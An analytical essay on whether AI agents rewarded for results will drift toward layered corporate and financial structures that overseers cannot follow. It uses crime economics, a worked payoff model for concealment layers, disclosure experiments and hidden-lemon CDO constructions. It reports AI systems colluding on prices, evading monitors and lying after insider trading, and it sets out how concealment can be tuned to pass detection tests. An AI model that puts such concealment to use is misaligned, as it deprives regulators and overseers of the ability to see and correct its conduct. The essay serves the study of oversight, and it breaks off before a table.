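# Autonomous agents and structural complexity built to escape oversight

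## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

Oversight means watching what a person, firm or machine does and correcting it when it goes wrong. How much tax inspectors, bank supervisors, auditors and employers can see depends partly on how those they oversee arrange their affairs. A business run through dozens of companies, bank accounts and countries is much harder to inspect than the same business run through one of each, even if every company keeps honest books. AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, have begun to trade, pay and buy on behalf of firms. The question is whether an agent rewarded for results will drift towards arrangements that its overseers cannot follow.

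In an invented case, a manufacturer has an AI agent buy an industrial resin and scores the agent on price. The competition authority requires every company that buys the resin to report each quarter how much it bought and from whom. If the agent buys through one company, the authority receives one report showing that a single buyer took 70% of the resin on sale, and it probably opens an inquiry. The agent could instead split the purchases equally among forty companies with different names and addresses. The authority would then receive forty accurate, punctual reports, each showing a share of 1.75%. Every company would have complied, but an official would have to suspect that the forty belong together before finding the dominant buyer.

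The authority is the *overseer*, meaning whoever has the job of seeing and correcting what an agent does, whether a regulator, an auditor, an employer, an AI developer or a monitoring system. The buyer is an *optimising agent*, a person, firm or AI system that searches for the course of action that scores best on some measure. *Structural complexity* is the number and entanglement of the entities, contracts, steps and legal regimes through which an activity runs. *Monitorability* is how likely an overseer with a given budget is to reach a correct view of what an agent is doing. The budget matters because with enough officials the authority could match up the forty companies in a week. Greater complexity need not reduce monitorability. A group with three hundred subsidiaries and a good ownership register may be easier to monitor than one company with false accounts.

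### A lighter duty and a lost view

Added structure can put a firm under a lighter rule, or it can leave the rule unchanged and make a breach harder to notice. Lawyers and journalists often use "regulatory arbitrage" for both.

The standard legal account is Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage*, in the Texas Law Review (2010). Fleischer defines the practice as manipulating the structure of a deal to exploit a "gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Such gaps exist because the law has to define its categories in advance, and no definition matches the economics exactly. A gap can arise when two regimes treat one transaction differently, when one regime treats two transactions with identical cash flows differently, or when the treatment changes over time. As an ancient example, Fleischer recounts that small Roman landowners sold themselves into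 slavery, because slaves paid no tax, and went on farming the same land under a landlord's protection until the emperor Valens banned this in 368.

Not everyone accepts so wide a definition. Frank Partnoy's earlier definition, which Fleischer quotes, covered only financial transactions designed to profit from differences between laws, though Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, later described the target in much the same terms as Fleischer. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on what the term covers and warns that stretching it to all legal avoidance encourages the view that regulation is futile. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, concludes that inconsistency between regimes is not necessarily a problem in itself, as when a bank issues an instrument that counts as debt for tax and as equity for capital rules.

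Regulatory arbitrage, in the narrow sense that is useful for thinking about oversight, means getting the same economic result under a lighter rule by changing its legal form, place or regulator. It can happen in full view. When the private equity firm Blackstone went public in 2007, it sold partnership units instead of ordinary shares. For tax purposes it presented its income as passive, which let it avoid corporate tax, and it used a subsidiary corporation to turn active fee income into dividends. For the purposes of the Investment Company Act, which governs funds that merely hold securities, it presented itself as an active manager. Fleischer treats this as a textbook case of exploiting the differences between two regimes. Because the offering was public, officials of both regimes could read how it worked.

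Loss of sight, by contrast, can occur without any change in the duty to report. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents where they can establish a causal link to the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that this link is hard to establish with AI agents. The harm may result from the interaction between a model, the tools it calls and the setting in which a customer runs it, and several firms may each hold part of the evidence. If no single firm can trace the cause of an incident, the authority may never receive a report of it.

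Some structures both lighten a legal duty and hide who is acting. Under a total-return swap, a bank pays a hedge fund whatever a block of shares would have earned it, so the fund has the economic position of a shareholder without holding the shares. Fleischer notes that hedge funds have used such swaps to avoid disclosure under the Williams Act, the American statute that requires investors to reveal large stakes in listed companies. Because the duty they avoid is a duty to disclose, the target company and the market also can't see who has built up a position.

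A rough way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would happen if the overseer could suddenly see everything. Blackstone would have kept its tax treatment until Congress changed the law. The resin buyer would face an inquiry under existing law, and its forty companies would incur accounting fees and bring it no benefit. The resin buyer's arrangement is *evasive structure*, meaning structure that would not be worth having if the overseer could see through it. The test does not sort every case cleanly. According to Fleischer, the most effective arbitrage techniques keep to the letter of the law but succeed only until the government discovers the loophole and closes it, so they are lawful and still depend on going unnoticed.

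The test also does not establish why the structure exists. Complexity is *deliberate* if someone built it in order to hide. It is *selected* if it survives because less visible conduct attracts less punishment, whether or not anyone intended to hide anything. It is *incidental* if it arises for other reasons, such as limiting liability, meeting local licensing rules or absorbing a company after a merger. The distinction matters more for AI than for people, because training can reward an arrangement that happens to escape notice even when no part of the system planned to, and an investigator who looks only for intent would miss it.

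### Five premises and a conclusion

The case for expecting evasive structure from optimising agents rests on five premises.

1. Agents optimise under rules that capture only part of their makers' intent.
2. Some of the conduct that scores well is conduct an overseer would stop on seeing it whole.
3. Added structure lowers the chance that the overseer sees it whole, and costs less than the agent gains by it.
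4. Agents can build such structure.
5. Overseers cannot restore their sight as cheaply as agents can obscure it.

If all five premises hold, optimisation tends to favour added structure, even if the agent has no malice. The argument fails if any premise fails. For example, an agent gains nothing from setting up forty companies if its best-scoring conduct would pass any inspection, or if the overseer can easily join the companies' records.

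Economists and lawyers have reached similar views about incomplete rules. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) likens the reward that a developer gives an AI system to a contract between an employer and an employee. Neither can cover every contingency, so although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Fleischer makes a similar point about the legal categories that regulators use. An AI agent in business therefore works under two incomplete specifications, its reward and the law. The argument needs only a training process or a market that keeps whatever scores well, so it can hold even if present systems do not optimise anything consistently. Hadfield and Koh cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences. A good deal of experimental evidence now exists on whether AI systems find gaps in the rules they work under.

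Two examples illustrate the premise about conduct that an overseer would stop. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes how a purchasing agent looking for the lowest price could agree with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount, which is close to the resin case. On the selling side, Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to hold prices above the competitive level in repeated price-setting games. They also point to evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. Any one price in such a market looks ordinary. Only someone who sees several sellers' prices over time can see the pattern, which is why the premise specifies conduct seen *whole*.

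Finance is most useful on the question of whether complex structures are worth their cost. Academic lawyers used to assume that deals take whatever form keeps down transaction costs, which are the costs of searching, negotiating, drafting and monitoring. Fleischer observed that many sophisticated deals are expensive and oddly structured, and that bad lawyering is a poor explanation when so much money is at stake. The better explanation is that lawyers accept higher transaction costs so long as the regulatory savings exceed them. For example, a company that would run best as a Delaware corporation incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. This is good evidence that firms will pay for complex structures when the savings exceed the cost, but weaker evidence that they do so to hide breaches, because most of the savings Fleischer describes come from lighter legal duties rather than undetected breaches.

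Fleischer also lists what limits the practice: the law itself, transaction costs, and professional, ethical and political constraints. Some of these may constrain an AI agent less. The tax literature that Fleischer reviews finds that aggressive planning raises a firm's value only where agency costs are low, meaning that the people running the firm reliably act for its owners. Hadfield and Koh expect that developers could design AI agents not to shirk, and that such agents might coordinate more easily than people do. If the tax finding and these expectations are right, a business staffed by agents could profit from structures that a human firm would find too troublesome to run. This is an inference from two separate literatures, and nobody has measured the effect. The assumption of low agency costs could also be wrong, since an agent that pursues something other than its owner's interest is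 itself a severe agency cost.

The history of finance can inform the premises that some conduct is worth stopping and that structural complexity benefits those who build it. It can also show how well overseers have kept up with human adversaries. It cannot show that AI systems exploit incomplete rules or that they can build and maintain such complex structures, so those two premises need evidence from AI systems themselves. The premise about how much effort overseers need to see through the complexity requires both kinds of evidence, because AI changes the effort involved in inspection as well as concealment.

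### AI agents in business in late 2026

How much agents already do alone depends on the task. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, says that firms across the sector are moving from experimenting with AI agents to deploying them (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). The FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Its guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that agents can take over parts of routine work in company treasuries, such as paying suppliers, sweeping idle balances and responding to margin calls, if someone carefully defines their permissions.

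Trials that gave agents wider discretion have gone less smoothly. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost. A later version with better tools and a second agent as "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's own offices. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the same system lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. These trials used 2025 models, and the field changes quickly. Even so, setting up and running forty companies requires wider discretion than paying invoices within set limits. Running a business through companies whose decisions AI agents make goes further still and raises questions of jurisdiction.

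Supervisors find even today's agents hard to deal with. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to the agent's freedom to choose how to pursue the goal its user sets. It can change its approach as it goes, recruit other AI systems as assistants, and make payments directly, so supervisors struggle to judge in advance what it might do. The agent's own explanation afterwards is of little help, because it need not correspond to how the agent reached its decision. One breach is also little guide to the next, so the usual method of collecting failures and issuing guidance against them works poorly. Reed and colleagues caution that agents under continuous monitoring, the obvious remedy, may learn to get round the monitor through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results.

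The rules also create difficulties. According to the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), financial regulation refers to decisions by "persons" or "firms" and assumes that algorithms execute predefined strategies under close human supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight, but without giving the firms that deploy the systems a clear duty to implement the specified measures. An emergency stop works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and subagents interacting at machine speed leave people little time to work that out while the system is running.

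The law is clearer about who answers for an agent. When the Dutch tax authority defended a discriminatory fraud-scoring system by saying that no human had decided to discriminate, the country's data protection authority rejected the argument, and responsibility stayed with the body that used the system. But the overseer often lacks the information to enforce that responsibility. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the developer knows the model's weaknesses, the deployer adapts it, the user knows the setting, and no one has the complete picture. Most of this complexity is incidental, since firms divided the work for ordinary commercial reasons. However, they also observe that a firm that monitors its AI thoroughly creates evidence against itself, while one that monitors little can plausibly plead ignorance. This kind of pressure produces selected complexity.

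Whether overseers can catch up is the least settled part of the argument. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that it pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while the European offices of leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000. But PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that bank regulators short of recruits have started building their own AI agents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) describes growing interest in tools that monitor trading across many institutions. Such a tool could make the forty resin buyers easy to connect, if the records contain something that links them. In 2025 Hadfield and Koh found that no identity or registration system for AI agents yet existed. The FCA now plans a framework that covers agent identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s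 FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the FCA and three other British regulators, sets out how they will work together as personal AI agents spread.

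## When added complexity pays the agent

A resin buyer that operates through forty companies has to register each one, keep separate accounts for each and coordinate them all. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the buyer gains by cornering the resin market, how much the competition authority would take from it if the scheme were discovered, and how much each extra company lowers the chance of discovery. The economics of crime offers a way to calculate this.

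Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, in which a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of any other use of the same time and resources. Offenders have much the same motives as other people but face different gains and losses. The analysis covers tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery. If an offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing f, the expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − pf, the gain minus the expected penalty.

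In this account the state sets p, by spending on police and courts. But offenders also spend money on staying hidden, and Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argued that the theory of law enforcement had largely ignored this half of the problem. Once offenders can hide, the state in effect offers them a "menu" of detection probabilities, one for each amount of effort they might put in. If the effort takes the form of added structure, the agent's payoff is

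U(k) = G − p(k)F − ck

Here k is the number of layers (companies, accounts or intermediaries) between the conduct and the overseer. G is the gain from the conduct, F is the penalty, p(k) is the chance of detection with k layers, and c is the cost of each layer. Another layer is worth adding if it cuts the expected penalty, p(k)F, by more than c.

Suppose an agent gains 100 by not complying, faces a penalty of 500 if caught, and gets zero if it complies. With no layers of added complexity, the overseer has a 40% chance of catching the agent, and each layer multiplies that chance by 0.7.

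| Layers | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Payoff at 5 a layer | Payoff at 30 a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 200 | −100 | −100 |
| 1 | 28% | 140 | −45 | −70 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 98 | −8 | −58 |
| 3 | 13.7% | 68.6 | +16.4 | −58.6 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 33.6 | +41.4 | −83.6 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 16.5 | +48.5 | −126.5 |
| 9 | 1.6% | 8.1 | +46.9 | −178.1 |

With no layers, the agent expects to lose 100 by committing the breach, so it complies. If each layer costs 5, the breach becomes profitable with the third layer. The seventh is the last worth adding, because an eighth would cost 5 and reduce the expected penalty by only 4.94. The agent's best expected payoff, with seven layers, is about +48.5.

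At a cost of 30 a layer, no number of layers makes the breach worthwhile. The first two layers save 60 and 42, more than they cost, but the agent still loses 58. The dividing line is about 13.3 a layer, at which five layers just break even. A high cost of hiding therefore deters an agent that has yet to break the rule, but one that has already broken it may still cover up. Sanchirico recounts how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen destroyed documents about its client Enron. According to the US government's brief, shredding spiked when the firm discovered that the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened an inquiry. The Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction because of faulty jury instructions.

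The factor of 0.7 is invented, and so is the assumption that it stays the same for every layer. That assumption treats each layer as a separate obstacle. If one person signs the bank forms for all forty resin companies, an official who notices the signature gets through forty layers at once.

Layers can also attract attention. Suppose each one hides as much as before but also raises the overseer's scrutiny, and with it the chance of detection, by half. Each layer then multiplies the chance of detection by 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. The first layer raises it from 40% to 42%, so adding layers no longer benefits the agent, even if building them takes no resources. If each layer raises scrutiny by only a fifth, the multiplier is 0.84. When building a layer subtracts 5 from the payoff, the agent does best with eleven layers and a payoff of about +16. The overseer has removed two-thirds of the agent's profit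 but has more structure to read than before.

### Heavier penalties and more hiding

Becker observed that if offenders are risk-neutral, only the product of the chance of capture (p) and the fine (f) matters to them. Raising fines costs much less than catching people, so the state could save money by letting p fall close to zero and making f very large. Becker thought this might explain why Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture.

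The advice looks worse once offenders can pay to hide. Sanchirico points out that a penalty discourages the violation but also encourages those who still commit it to spend more on avoiding detection. If the penalty in the example doubles to 1,000, and each layer still costs 5, the agent builds nine layers instead of seven. The chance of detection halves to 1.6%, so the expected penalty stays at about 16. The agent's profit falls from 48.5 to 38.9, mostly because it pays for two more layers. Sanchirico counts this spending as part of the effective sanction, since a dollar spent on avoiding a fine hurts the offender as much as a dollar of fine, but for society the spending is pure waste.

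A fine alone would have to be about 16,100, some 160 times the gain, to deter this agent. If the agent could not hide, a fine of 250 would be enough. Raising the cost of a layer from 5 to a little over 13 would have the same effect as the 16,100 fine, which is an argument for measures that act on structure directly.

More formal work supports the doubt about very large fines. Malik (1990) showed in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that when offenders can pay to lower the chance of capture, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best. In an article on cartels also called *Crime and punishment*, Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013) constructed a model in which a higher general level of punishment can increase crime. The payoff formula above cannot produce that result, because it fixes the size of the offence. Langlais extended Malik's analysis and found that harsher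 policy can lead to fewer arrests while offenders commit more crimes. An authority that treats a fall in cases as success could therefore be mistaking better concealment for less crime.

Penalising concealment has the same problem as penalising the offence. It gives the offender a reason to conceal less, but also a reason to hide any concealment that remains. Sanchirico concluded that rules of evidence and investigation that make hiding harder often work better than tougher sanctions for obstruction.

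### Whether readers treat complexity as bad news

The multiplier determines most of these results, and its value depends on how readers respond to a complicated structure. Economists have studied this response mainly in consumer markets, where the reader is a buyer trying to work out a price.

*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) offers a model to explain why sellers of identical financial products charge different prices, and why prices stay above cost even with many sellers. Each firm chooses a price and how complicated to make it. The more complicated the prices, the fewer buyers work out which offer is cheapest. Informed buyers go to the cheapest firm and the others pick more or less at random, so a firm with a high price can still make sales. Firms make their prices more complicated as competition increases, because a firm with many rivals has little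 chance of being the cheapest and depends more on confused buyers. This result depends on the model's assumptions. In *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication* (Carlin and Manso, 2009), where investors learn over time, obfuscation falls as competition rises.

Laboratory markets support the core of the idea. In *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett, 2024), a study for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, two sellers offered identical goods to two buyers. Each good cost 100 tokens to make and was worth 800 to the buyer, and standard theory predicts a price at or just above 100. In some sessions sellers had to state one price, and in others they could split it into eight or sixteen parts, which buyers had to add up. Average transaction prices were more than 70% higher with sixteen parts than with one, and buyers' mistake rate rose by more than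 16 percentage points. When one seller set a low price, the other could often profit most by charging more and making the price complicated. With four sellers the effect on prices was about half as large, but buyers made mistakes 20.1% of the time instead of 9.9%. An earlier experiment, *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*, found that high-priced sellers chose complicated tariffs more often, as Carlin's model implies, though the evidence was weaker with human buyers than with simulated ones.

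By contrast, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in the same year, argued that concealment fails if buyers are sceptical. Milgrom returned to the subject in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008). Suppose product quality ranges from 1 to 10, with each score equally likely, and sellers can prove it for free. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or better gain by disclosing their quality. Buyers then assume that the remaining silent sellers average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 disclose too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only sellers with a 1 stay silent and buyers can infer their quality.

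The same reasoning applies to obscurity if a complicated report leaves its reader sufficiently unsure. A firm with nothing to hide would report plainly, so an overseer would treat complexity as almost an admission that the firm is hiding something. In the payoff model, that overseer's scrutiny pushes the multiplier above 1. Theorists have continued to find settings where this reasoning holds. In Escudé (2026), *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, the sender gathers information secretly and has limited ability to misreport it, and a maximally sceptical receiver learns everything the sender has found out.

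Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested the two views against each other. They put 294 participants into new pairs in each of thirty rounds, with one as sender and the other as receiver. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could choose to present it as a single number or as a sum of up to twenty computer-generated numbers, each between −10 and 10. The receiver had sixty seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, and both learned the true number after each round. If receivers were sceptical enough, every sender with a number above 1 would choose a simple report.

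Senders instead used reports of five or fewer numbers less than half the time, and the average length was 9.7. Senders with a 9 or 10 mostly reported plainly, as unraveling predicts, but most with a 1 or 2 chose the maximum length of twenty, and those in the middle of the range often used long reports too. The long reports misled receivers, who guessed too high by 1.2 on average when the number was 1 and by 0.9 when it was 2. A sender with a 2 earned about 71% more than under full unraveling, while receivers earned about 30% less.

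Receivers knew that a long report typically meant a low number, and even overestimated how low, but failed to act on this. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants what number had typically lain behind the longest reports, those of sixteen or more numbers. The average answer was 2.5, below the true figure of 3.6, yet during the game the same people had guessed 4.2. Only 12.6% held beliefs too favourable to senders. Overconfidence was more common. Of the 160 who also took a short addition test, 33.8% thought they had done better than they had. Someone who adds up twenty numbers, gets 7 and trusts the sum has no reason to ask why a sender with a 7 would have hidden it. In statistical models of the guesses, overconfidence could reproduce the errors for middling numbers, but naive beliefs alone could not.

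Feedback over the thirty rounds did not solve the problem. Receivers improved somewhat, while senders with low numbers learned to use longer reports. In Jin, Luca and Martin's earlier experiment, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015), senders also withheld unfavourable news, in that case by staying silent, but repeated feedback brought behaviour close to full disclosure. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann report in their review of laboratory work that disclosure is often incomplete even with silence. Readers seem to find complexity harder to discount than silence, perhaps because it gives them an answer of sorts.

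The experiment is good evidence that readers under-react to complexity, but a competition authority is in a very different position from a student with a minute to spare. It can demand a simpler report, compare several filings, come back next month, and use software to add the twenty numbers at once. But obscurity can benefit an agent even when its readers are neither naive nor overconfident. In Ellison and Wolitzky (2009), *A Search Cost Model of Obfuscation*, buyers are fully rational, and firms still gain by making products slower to inspect, because inspection takes up buyers' time. Time is similarly limited for an official with forty files to read in a week.

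Complexity is also not always a bad sign. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) found that the complexity of company disclosures does not simply rise as performance worsens, and explained this by suggesting that managers use complicated reports sometimes to obscure and sometimes to inform. An overseer who treated every complicated group as guilty would waste effort on the large amount of incidental complexity in business. This is a practical reason to doubt that the multiplier rises above 1 on its own.

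### The agent's own costs

Assuming that each layer takes a fixed amount of resources overstates how much the agent gains from adding layers, because the layers also have to work together and the people or systems running them have to keep track of the pretense.

Sanchirico gives the best account of these drawbacks among human offenders. One way to hide wrongdoing is to avoid creating evidence, and American lawyers routinely tell clients not to put things in writing. But without notes, people in organisations forget what a meeting decided, repeat work and misunderstand each other. Prosecutors relied largely on phone logs and worksheets kept in the ordinary course of business to convict the businesswoman Martha Stewart and her broker, who had lied to investigators about a share sale. An AI agent running forty companies faces the same dilemma, because it needs some record of which company holds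 what, and an investigator would want that record.

Mistakes may matter more than fees. Suppose that each layer carries a 2% chance of an error that exposes the whole arrangement, such as a payment from the wrong account. In the example where each layer costs 5, evasion then becomes unprofitable, since even the best choice, four layers, loses about 3. With a 1% chance of such an error, six layers yield about +19. Small differences in reliability therefore determine whether the structure is worth building, and improvements that make AI agents better at honest work would also make them better at running such structures. The agents in Anthropic's 2025 vending-machine trials were far less reliable than they would need to be to run forty companies.

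The helpers may also be unreliable because they might reveal the scheme. Human conspiracies break down because members talk, and Sanchirico recommends procedures that exploit "the sociological fragility of their collusive arrangements". Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to coordinate more easily than people, so an agent that delegates to other AI systems might avoid this weakness. But it might also acquire a worse one, because a subagent trained by its developer to answer an auditor's questions frankly would give the scheme away and lose nothing by doing so.

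Building structure also has to work better for the agent than the alternatives, which include persuading the official that its purchases are harmless, finding a lawful arrangement under a lighter rule, and lying. Sanchirico points out that the fair comparison is with a lie that goes undetected, which takes more work than it seems to. A successful liar has to anticipate every witness and inconsistency that an investigator might find, and probably spends at least an hour for every hour the investigator spends. Still, one false statement takes far less preparation than forty companies, whose one advantage over a lie is that every report they file is true. An agent under pressure may also not think beyond the first question. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, a language model told to obey securities law traded on inside information and then lied about it, without building any structure.

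### Building and reading with AI

AI could make it easier both to add a layer of complexity and to see through one. Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, economists writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, argue that in finance the first effect is currently stronger. Banks that adopt AI gain an immediate advantage in trading and managing risk, so their rivals have to follow, and supervisors can do little to slow them. Supervisors have smaller budgets and compete for the same scarce experts, while a first-rate private AI system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Such systems are good at finding regulatory arbitrage, for example in capital rules, and can exploit a gap faster than human officials can respond. Danielsson's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* describes the contest as an arms race that the authorities "currently seem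 set to lose".

Danielsson and Uthemann add two arguments about incentives. The first is the "defender's dilemma", in which an attacker needs only one breach while the defender must guard the whole system. The second is that fines, damaged reputations and clawed-back bonuses do not deter an algorithm, and responsibility for its decisions is hard to assign to any one firm or person. In the payoff model, AI lowers c and p and weakens F.

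The defender's dilemma, in which a defender must stop every attack but an attacker needs to succeed only once, fits attacks on the financial system, such as breaking into a payment network, better than it fits concealment. A hidden structure has to stay hidden in every filing, every year, while an overseer needs to find only one link between its parts. Because records last, overseers may later examine them with better tools than those available when the structure was built.

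An agent that loses nothing when the overseer catches it has no reason to conceal its conduct. In the model, F is then zero and every layer wastes c. An AI agent has something to lose if detection ends the profitable conduct, or if the firm that pays the fine builds it into the agent's score. Either way, the same potential loss gives the agent a reason to comply and a reason to hide. Selected complexity is the exception because it needs no working deterrent. If developers or firms shut down or retrain the agents they catch, the ones that remain will tend to be those whose conduct was hard to detect.

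Danielsson and Uthemann propose connecting a supervisor's AI directly to a bank's, which they think is technically straightforward, so that the supervisor can test how the bank's system would respond instead of waiting for periodic reports. They also propose federated learning, in which each authority trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Authorities that are not allowed to share records could then learn to recognise a structure even if each sees only part of it. Danielsson expects such measures to narrow the gap but not close it. Bank regulators had begun to build their own AI agents by 2026, but no one has measured whether the cost of understanding structures is falling more slowly than the cost of building them. The argument that supervisors are losing rests on their real disadvantages in budgets, salaries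 and speed, but these are only indirect evidence about concealment.

In the payoff model, an equal race does appear to favour the builder. If AI cuts the cost of a layer from 30 to 5, the agent in the example goes from complying to building seven layers. Better reading can reverse this. If each layer leaves at least 88% of the previous chance of detection, instead of 70%, evasion at 5 a layer is no longer worthwhile. But if the cost then falls to 1, even layers that each reduce the chance of detection by just 5% are worth building, and 45 of them yield about +35. As the cost approaches zero, evasion stays profitable at any multiplier below 1, because the agent can keep adding layers until the expected penalty almost disappears. When structure is nearly free, reading each layer a little better will not be enough, so the overseer has to treat added structure itself as a reason to look harder,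 as the unraveling argument requires. Computational hardness may also make some structures impractical for any overseer to read.

The money and effort needed to add a layer depend on the kind of layer. A company must be registered, pass a bank's checks to open an account and usually have a human director, and AI does little to reduce the money and effort this takes. Dividing a task among a hundred subagents on one firm's servers requires none of these steps.

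## Structures that cannot be checked even when fully disclosed

An overseer can have every record of a structure and still not know what it does, because working that out may take more steps than any computer could perform. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) showed that this could happen with securities much like those banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis. The result rests on an unproved assumption about which problems are hard for computers, and it starts from an older puzzle about used cars.

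Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000 to both its owner and a buyer, and one car in five is a worthless *lemon*, an asset that the seller knows is bad but the buyer can't tell from a good one. A buyer will pay at most $800 for a car picked at random. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the market collapses. The economist George Akerlof, who described this problem in 1970, also looked at why used cars do sell in practice. One reason is that sellers may need cash. Trade survives if owners value their good cars at least $200 less than buyers do. This minimum gap is the *lemon cost*.

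Banks can lower the lemon cost by pooling assets. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools many loans and divides the income into layers called tranches. The senior tranche has first claim on the income, and the junior tranche gets whatever is left. A shorter article of the same title by Arora and colleagues gives the example of 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million or nothing, with a senior tranche that gets the first $80 million. If the default rate is 15% instead of 10%, the pool's expected income falls by $5 million, but the senior tranche's expected income falls by only about $150,000, because the number of defaults seldom goes far above 20. A bank that sells the senior tranche and keeps the junior one therefore sells the part whose value depends least on what the bank alone knows. Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that in a model of this kind the lemon cost of a single CDO approaches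 zero as the number of assets grows.

### Gathering the lemons

A large bank sells many CDOs and can choose which loans go into each. Arora and colleagues represent its choices as a two-sided graph. The points on one side are classes of similar assets, such as mortgages in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. The points on the other side are derivatives, securities whose value depends on those assets. A line joins each derivative to every class it takes an asset from. Everyone can see the whole graph, but only the bank knows which classes are lemons.

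An invented example shows why the placement of bad assets matters. A bank sells ten derivatives, each based on 100 assets, and each asset pays with probability one half. A derivative pays 1 if at least 40 of its assets pay, and nothing otherwise. The bank then replaces 20 of the 1,000 assets with lemons, which never pay.

| Position of the 20 lemons | Chance that a derivative pays | Expected payout of all ten | Loss |
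|---|---|---|---|
| No lemons | 98.2% | 9.82 | – |
| Two in each derivative | 97.3% | 9.73 | 0.10 |
| All in one derivative | 54.4% for that one, 98.2% for the rest | 9.39 | 0.44 |

With no lemons, the number of paying assets in a derivative averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the threshold of 40 is two standard deviations below the average. Two lemons lower the average to 49, and twenty lower it to 40, which makes the payout only slightly more likely than not. The assets lose ten expected payments whether the lemons are spread evenly or gathered in one derivative, so gathering them costs the bank nothing, and buyers who assume an even spread overpay by 0.34. In a derivative on D assets, the seller needs on the order of √D lemons, which for 10,000 assets is 100, or 1% of the pool.

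In a market this small, buyers would see nothing odd, however much computing power they had, because nothing marks the 20 bad assets. The bank leaves a trace only when it rigs many derivatives with assets from the same lemon classes, because it then has to draw on those classes unusually often. This creates a *dense subgraph*, a set of classes and a set of derivatives with more lines between them than chance would produce. Arora and colleagues call the rigged derivatives a "booby trap". A randomly assembled portfolio almost never contains one large enough to be profitable, so a buyer who found one would have good evidence of tampering.

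The trap is hard to find. If 100 classes out of 1,000 are lemons, there are more than 10^139 possible sets of 100 to examine. Comparing derivatives two at a time is much quicker, but the bank can defeat it. In a market with 10,000 asset classes and 1,600 assets in each derivative, two honest derivatives share about 256 classes, give or take 13. If each rigged derivative takes an extra 80 assets from the same 1,000 lemon classes, two of them share only about six more classes, which is within the normal variation. Other known methods detect larger traps by adding up small excesses over the whole graph. The bank therefore has to keep the trap small enough to pass every known test but large enough to be worth planting, and Arora and colleagues identified a range of sizes that appears to meet both conditions.

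### The cost to buyers with limited computation

The proof relies on the *densest subgraph assumption*, which is that, for suitable sizes, no polynomial-time method can tell a random graph from one with a planted dense subgraph noticeably better than guessing. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and computer scientists usually call such methods feasible. The assumption is more specialised than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, because it concerns typical graphs, whereas P ≠ NP requires only that some instances of a problem be hard.

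Under this assumption, Arora and colleagues proved that sellers can construct derivatives with a much higher lemon cost for buyers limited to feasible computation than for buyers without that limit. They define the lemon cost as the difference between a portfolio's expected payout with no lemons and its expected payout with the largest possible number of them, placed as harmfully as the seller can. Only a buyer with unlimited computation can refuse every portfolio that contains a trap.

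In the table below, N is the number of asset classes, M the number of derivatives, D the number of assets in each derivative, and n the number of lemon classes that buyers expect. The formulas omit constants and minor factors. The figures in brackets are for 10,000 classes and 2,500 derivatives with 1,600 assets each.

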